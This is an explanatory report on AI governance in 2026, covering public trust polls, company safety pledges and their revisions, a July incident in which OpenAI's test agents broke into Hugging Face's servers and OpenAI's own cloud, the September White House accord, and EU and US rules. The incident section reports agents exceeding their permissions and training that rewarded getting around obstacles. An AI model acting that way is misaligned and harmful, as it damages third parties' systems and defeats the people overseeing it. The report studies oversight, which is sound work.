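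Public bodies are currently weak on expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models, has a budget of $15 million. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* (2026) considers this too little to assess models reliably, and notes that the tests are voluntary, so companies can opt out. More funding would fix some of this. Slow rulemaking is harder to fix, but Hadfield and Freedman suggest that governments specify outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and leave the methods to others. An agency wouldn't have to rewrite such a rule each time the technology changed, but it would still have to measure the outcome, which is easier for car crashes than for rare disasters.

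The objection that has gained the most force in 2026 is the risk of political abuse. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) describes what followed an executive order that set up a supposedly voluntary evaluation process for frontier models. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the controls too complex to enforce and shut the models down. Weeks later, after private negotiations, Fable returned with tighter restrictions.

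Londoño objects mainly to how this happened. The government published no expert evaluation and no standard that the models had failed, and there was no obvious way to appeal. A company that didn't know the rules could only try to stay on good terms with the administration. Londoño thinks drug-style approval would also be a bad way to govern AI, because it invites regulatory capture and retaliation, but it would at least come with published reasons, appeals and limits set by Congress. In a later post, *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), Londoño argues that the government's power to punish AI companies still has few clear limits.

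Third Way, a centrist think tank, concluded from the same shutdown that vetting should be mandatory and that models that fail should not be released to the public. Third Way and Londoño disagree about how much the state should control, but both dislike a process that officials improvise. Londoño wants Congress to write a narrow law that covers only significant risks, while Wheeler wants an agency with a broader mandate. Neither defends unlimited discretion for officials or companies.

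Governments aren't always cautious, either. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that since 2022 many policymakers have dismantled safety oversight because they believe this will help their country win the AI race. Ramos also sees governments in a race to the bottom, as they compete for investment from a few large AI companies. Much like a company with rivals, a government in this position counts business taken from other countries as a benefit and tolerates harm to get it. Even if a national regulator stops companies at home from undercutting one another, other countries can still undercut it by setting looser limits.

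### Whom the public trusts

If democratic consent is a reason for public control, public opinion matters. Americans want more regulation of AI but have little confidence in anyone who might regulate it.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February, 67% had "not too much" or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 59% had that little confidence in US companies to "develop and use AI responsibly". The questions cover different jobs, so the results don't show that Americans would rather have companies in charge. Someone could expect a company to behave fairly well and still want an outsider to check.

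Confidence in government also seems to depend on who is running it. Between 2024, under President Biden, and 2026, under President Trump, the share of Democrats without confidence in federal AI regulation rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. (Both groups include independents who lean towards the party.) Respondents may have been judging the administration more than the idea of regulation. Many people in both parties evidently expect the other side to misuse regulatory power, which fits Londoño's concern about political abuse.

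Other polls find little trust in companies. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI development.

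Political institutions do not, in general, inspire more public confidence than technology companies. In a June poll (Gallup, 2026), 20% of respondents had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 27% for the presidency and 9% for Congress, which would have to write any federal AI law. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of the 2,140 adults surveyed in September trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, although about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

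In October, Navigator Research asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Independent experts outside government and the industry were chosen by 48%, a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration by 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation by 21% each, while 17% trusted nobody on the list. The preference for experts doesn't settle who should be in charge, because somebody still has to appoint the experts, pay them and make companies obey them.

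## How well have AI companies kept the limits they set themselves?

Since 2023, the largest AI developers have promised to limit their work, both in pledges to governments and in their own policies. They have kept many of the easier promises but loosened or dropped some of the harder ones. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept a promise.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, accepted the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to red-team their models (search them for dangerous behaviour) before major public releases, to share information about risks, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.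 They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers someone would need to copy a model. The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

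The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best where a promise suited their business. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which is also a form of advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is too high to fit with 11 zeros and a top score of 66.7%.)

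A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. It doesn't prove that the company broke it, since a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Some points were easy to earn. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, and Meta earned its child-protection point by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The study can't show how much the companies would have done without the pledge. The 53% is probably best read as the share of the promises that an outsider could verify.

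### How the companies' safety frameworks changed

The White House commitments had no point at which a company had to stop, and safety frameworks were supposed to supply one. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model has them. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, explains how developers set thresholds to keep extreme risks at levels they consider acceptable. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, a pledge archived by AGORA, a group of leading developers agreed to publish such frameworks and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

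Each company chose its own thresholds and could rewrite them, as OpenAI did when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion, such as political manipulation, as one of the framework's severe risks. It also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that it said so publicly and judged that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. A month earlier, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had criticised another of the company's safety documents because he thought it biased OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

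Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025 by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and expanding its coverage of models that might resist being corrected or shut down.

Anthropic has kept one demanding safety promise but dropped a more important one. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, as its policy required, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or similar weapon. But about a week before the release, it had narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against theft by some of its own employees. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its 2023 policy, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version relied more on published risk reports and plans. Anthropic argued that pausing on its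 own would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on.

Some revision is reasonable, because researchers keep learning about the risks and how to test for them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tells readers to expect significant revisions. The timing of a revision matters, though. A company may have learned something if it changes a threshold long before any model approaches it, but one that relaxes a requirement days before it would apply exempts itself. Dropping a pledge to pause because competitors are racing ahead also defeats the pledge's purpose, since that is when it matters most.

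### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Some of the usual safeguards had been deliberately switched off for the test. The agents were looking for the test's answers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

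| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI's agents break into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems |
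| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report that describes the missed warnings |

OpenAI noticed the first signs, but Hugging Face was the first to stop the agents on its own systems and the first to tell the public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent, which the company detected and analysed largely with its own AI. OpenAI (2026) also found unusual activity internally, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the damage by the time OpenAI's staff made contact. If the victim had been a small company without a good security team, the public might have learned of the break-in much later or not at all.

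After the intrusion, OpenAI withdrew the unreleased research model that had driven most of it, tightened controls in ways that somewhat hindered its research, and asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. It also delayed its next major model, Astra. OpenAI was fairly candid in the August report, conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and that its training may have rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

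This candour came under pressure. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement, and Fortune (2026) described demands for more from researchers and executives across the industry. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had reached outside systems during testing only in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. (A later section covers the lawsuits and investigations that followed.)

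The incident also exposed a gap in the earlier promises. The 2023 commitment on red-teaming applied to major public releases, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model. OpenAI's own framework went further and required safeguards during development for models at its highest risk level, "Critical". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts thought the break-in showed that OpenAI's models had reached that level in cybersecurity. But OpenAI wrote the definition and decides whether a model meets it. Its July statement said only that its internal safety bodies would consider the matter once its review was complete.

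### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a new set of promises at the White House called the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, didn't sign.

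Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
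3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that problems are fixed.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. It covers models in training, so it would apply to an unreleased research model, and it directly addresses unauthorised hacking. It also separates the people who run the controls from those who check them. In June, the on-call staff at OpenAI who received the alert decided the test could continue. An internal team with the authority to overrule them might have stopped it.

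But the wording is very general. Under the internal-team requirement, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a company must "empower an internal team" to check the controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out what a company would still have to decide, including what the team examines, how often, whether outsiders do some of the work, and how much sensitive information they can see. A company could make weak choices on all of these and still claim to comply.

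The accord also has no penalty for violations and no public body to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies set the standards, choose the auditors and correct their own failures, so the accord is self-regulation with a third-party audit added. The board committee is the closest thing to an enforcer, but OpenAI already had one before the Hugging Face incident, the Safety and Security Committee, and it didn't prevent the incident.

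It is too early to judge whether the signatories have complied. An outsider would need to see the auditors' findings, but under the accord those go to the company's board. The public knew even less about another voluntary framework that the government and leading AI companies agreed to in August, as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) suggests.

### Proposals for stricter limits

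In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that would limit the autonomy of its own models. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it.

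A model that followed this rule would have abandoned OpenAI's hacking test rather than break into another company. But getting models to follow it is difficult. OpenAI's agents learned some of their bad habits in training, which sometimes rewarded them for finishing a task even when the method was wrong. Microsoft hasn't yet used the draft code in training, so the code has no record of success or failure. The company intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

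In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a different proposal, that leading developers agree to limit their models' capability until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a replacement for the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), the limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a chunk of text such as a word or part of a word. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. Lower scores mean better predictions. With natural logarithms, a model that always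 gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score about 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at scores of around 0.68 to 0.7.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each giving it a probability of 25%. The negative logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39, is averaged over the word's tokens. A model that splits the word into two tokens averages 0.69, while one that splits it into three averages 0.46 and looks much more capable. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit on this average would restrict Anthropic first. Companies could fix this particular problem by measuring the score per character on the same text, and Pachocki also proposes using other measurements.

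Agreeing on a number might be easier than getting companies to keep to it. Pachocki's proposal needs somebody to check the scores and a reason for companies to stop at the limit. Fauchet (2026) wants companies to take any agreement to governments around the world, and argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind them. This is the competition problem from the earlier model. Shared limits could solve it, but only if each company believed that the others were keeping to them.

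### The companies' defence

The companies do not accept that they have to choose between safety and progress. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said after signing the accord that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" and that developers were moving together. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the accord a start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks went further and welcomed the companies' acceptance of responsibility for AI safety. Huang's claim is plausible for a chatbot that customers would abandon if it were unsafe, but it is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own account of the incident, in which tighter controls slowed its research.

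A better argument for voluntary rules is that they let companies experiment. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, and a company can try a method and replace it within weeks if it doesn't work. Wang and colleagues criticize the 2023 commitments but grant that voluntary measures allow this, and that companies can use them to work in similar ways in countries with different laws. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a self-regulatory standard, but says it leaves questions unanswered.

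Companies have also made sacrifices to keep some of their promises. Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Opus 4 and has refused to drop two limits on military use (discussed in a later section). OpenAI delayed a major model, and both companies have given outside evaluators more access. These examples show that self-imposed limits can change what a company does. But each company decided for itself when to make a sacrifice and how large it should be. A promise is most useful to outsiders when the company would prefer to break it, and in that situation the company needs a reason to keep it beyond its own good intentions.

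### What made self-regulation work in other industries

Chemical manufacturers and nuclear power companies both turned to self-regulation after disasters, with very different results.

In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which committed its members to codes of practice on safety and pollution. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used official records of toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies. They found that members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members, and they found some evidence that members reduced them more slowly.

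King and Lenox blame the lack of explicit penalties. A company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the hard work to others. Companies chose whether to join, which limits the comparison, and the study measured pollution, so it doesn't show whether members had fewer accidents. It is still evidence against the idea that a shared code and peer pressure are enough.

The nuclear industry did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them, which is why Joseph Rees's history of INPO is called *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect and rate each plant. It shows the ratings to the industry's chief executives when they meet,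 so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion matters most.

Even so, embarrassment did not always work. INPO spent years privately warning the owner of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, about poor management, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top two executives soon left. INPO's warnings had much more effect once a public regulator had closed the plant.

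Rees provides a detailed history but no comparison group. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is unclear exactly how much of the later improvement INPO caused. But the contrast with Responsible Care suggests which conditions matter for self-regulation.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The 2026 AI accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Mostly the companies themselves | Teams from the industry's own institute | Internal teams and an outside auditor that the company chooses |
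| Who sees the results | Mainly the company | The chief executives of all the companies | The company's own board |
| Penalty for poor performance | No explicit one | Loss of standing, with a regulator that can close the plant | None announced |
| Competition between members | Yes | Little, since most had local monopolies | Intense |

AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's reasons to cooperate. Only a few developers lead the field, and one company's accident can harm the rest, which may be why executives at other AI companies pressed OpenAI for details of the Hugging Face break-in. But an AI company could lose its lead by spending longer on safety, while a nuclear company lost few customers that way. AI developers also treat many of their methods as trade secrets, so they can't share them as freely as nuclear companies could.

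The signatories could copy parts of INPO without a new law, by having one body inspect them all to the same standard and show every chief executive the results. They can't create a regulator with the power to shut them down, and the accord refers only vaguely to future laws. Trump opposes new federal AI legislation, so a company that neglects its promises has little reason to expect such a regulator soon.

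## What can governments require of AI companies today?

A company that breaks the September accord faces no fine, but several governments now have rules that carry penalties. The European Union can fine the developer of a powerful general-purpose model and order the model off the market. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest developers. The United States has no comparable federal law, although in June 2026 its government forced two of Anthropic's models offline by treating access to them as an export.

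### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and for systems built for a particular use. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category that depends mainly on how much computing power went into training. According to The Next Web, official guidance lists four systemic risks: help with biological attacks, loss of control, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation.

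*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) sets out what the developer of such a model must do. It must notify the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold. It must also submit a safety framework and, around the time of release, a report on the model's test results and safeguards. After release, it must report serious incidents. The details of the framework and report come from a voluntary code of practice, which 24 developers have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign, so it must show that it complies with the Act in another way.

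These duties began in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains, the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce the model's risks. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The office's most important power over a dangerous model is to restrict its access to the European market, which Stan describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

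The AI Office has started gently. The European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives a slightly later date and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright.

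The break-in at Hugging Face came less than three weeks before the AI Office gained its powers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented incidents at AI labs as the first real test of the rules. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This is more accountability than the accord imposes on any signatory, though questioning is still far short of a fine.

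### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, education, policing and access to essential services, as well as safety components in regulated products. The provider must manage the system's risks, check its data for bias and design it for the human oversight described earlier, then register the system and declare that it complies.

The deployer has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears. However, Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies.

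Most providers assess their own compliance, and no regulator has to approve the system first. A provider also decides whether its system counts as high-risk, which can be difficult. In one study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. If a provider gets the classification wrong, a national authority can later inspect premises without warning, demand datasets, sometimes obtain source code, and order a recall. Deployers that break their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the compliance site Agent Liability EU.

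The main duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to start most of them in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready, so the July amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that a stand-alone system already on the market by its deadline is exempt from the new requirements unless someone substantially modifies it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

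The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, and since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. But a company that sells software to rank job applicants has another year before it must meet the Act's main requirements.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

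AI companies used to rewrite their safety frameworks at will. Under California's SB 53, a developer can still loosen its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It breaks the law if it ignores its framework. California doesn't set the thresholds, so a company with a weak framework can comply more easily than one with a strict framework.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts if it substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody physically, might not qualify.

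New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that these developers must publish safety frameworks and disclose critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

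A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company these laws cover, and a much smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. Companies may worry more about the publicity of a state investigation.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began over the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

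Even without an AI law, the FTC can act against AI companies for unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for a certain danger but doesn't, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. This gives voluntary promises some legal force. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a company that has said nothing about its testing is harder to accuse of deception.

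The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It can impose an order, often through a settlement, and seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2023 it used such an order to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The ban followed years of alleged misidentifications, and the agency has no power to approve a system before it is used.

The table compares these powers.

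| | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems | California, New York and Illinois | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers, with extra duties for models with systemic risk | Providers and deployers | Large frontier developers | Most businesses |
| Before release | Safety framework and model report | Self-assessment, registration and declaration | Published safety framework | Nothing specific to AI |
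| After release | Report serious incidents | Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Report critical incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Keep claims truthful and avoid unfair practices |
| Who checks | AI Office | Usually the provider, then public authorities | State officials, plus independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | FTC staff |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation in California, and for a first violation in New York | Usually none until a company breaks an order |
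| Who can order a stop | AI Office | National authorities or AI Office | No approval stage, so a state would have to go to court | FTC, by order or through a court |
| Start | Enforceable since August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 in California, January 2027 in the others | Already in force |

### Federal testing and the June shutdown

OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to voluntary government testing of their models in August 2024, with the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added another voluntary process, which lets the government review a powerful new model for up to 30 days before its release. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that officials announced in August that they had finished the framework for these reviews but didn't disclose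 its contents.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could act without a company's consent. It used a letter to impose the export controls described earlier, which led Anthropic to shut off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new regulation normally needs.

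The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill to extend export controls to remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's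 customers sued to overturn the order.

The restrictions ended without a court ruling on the matter. On 26 June the department allowed selected partners to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. So the US government can stop a frontier model quickly by stretching a law written for other purposes, but it may not be able to do so again if a company fights the order in court.

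### Why Congress hasn't filled the gap

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace these improvised powers. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes a bill Warner introduced in July to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. In September, Warner and Senator Brian Schatz proposed a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. Mills reports that their second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost a developer about $91 million.

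On 29 September, the day the companies signed their accord at the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass the September bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz objected. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill itself, and Cruz's objection is little evidence of how much support it had. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a Senate hearing at which Cruz warned that rules would impose heavy compliance costs on startups, developers and users. Cruz also called government guidance documents "something out of Orwell".

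Negotiators from both parties had been working on a different Senate bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft included a duty of care for AI companies and a power for the federal government to block unsafe models. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September. In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers to be technically able to slow down or shut off models that cost $100 million or more to train.

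Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

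The court requirement makes sense as a reaction to the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, because a judge would have asked the Commerce Department for evidence first. But "imminent" is a demanding test for an unreleased model, and once a danger is plainly imminent, it may be too late to prevent. In an essay published days before the shutdown and quoted by Rozenshtein, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported a power to block models found "to present unacceptable risks". That wording would let the government act earlier.

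Several of these proposals would also override (pre-empt) state laws. The draft from which Obernolte and Trahan took their bill would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp, and Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism for this provision. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws too, though the company admitted that its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. President Trump has tried to discourage state laws without waiting for Congress. His December 2025 order told federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and restrict some of those states' federal funding, Mollenkamp reports in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*.

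The best argument for federal pre-emption of state AI laws is that a frontier model is the same product in every state. Filing similar reports in California, New York and Illinois under different definitions and deadlines adds little safety. But pre-emption would remove the only binding American rules written for frontier developers, which would be reasonable only if the federal law replacing them required testing and imposed real penalties. Pre-emption could also be limited to how developers build models, leaving in place state rules on how hospitals or employers use them.

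### Whether the rules fit autonomous agents

Europe's rules are the most demanding in the table, but lawmakers wrote most of them before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small vending-machine shop that Anthropic's Claude model ran in the company's office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version did much better there, but when the same system moved to the *Wall Street Journal*'s office, it gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000.

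A regulator who had checked the improved agent in Anthropic's office would have learned little about how it would behave at the newspaper. An agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, all of which can change after release. The AI Act, however, classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, so a general office assistant may not count as high-risk. Suppose a company uses a legal agent to read leases, then gives it the same documents during a lawsuit. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the agent might now be close to evaluating evidence for a court, which is a high-risk use, although nobody has changed its software.

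Companies also have a large say in the details. The European bodies that write the technical standards draw most of their members from companies, and charities and academics often lack the money to take part. The accuracy standard describes how to measure accuracy but sets no minimum score. Under the code of practice for models, developers similarly choose "appropriate" measures and justify them. This flexibility lets the rules keep up with new methods, but it makes violations hard to prove because a company can argue that its choice was appropriate.

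Stopping an agent can be harder than the Act implies. An automatic shutdown works only if someone anticipated the problem that should trigger it, and a rollback requires a safe state to return to. Neither helps much once an agent has taken an action that is hard to reverse, such as sending money to a stranger.

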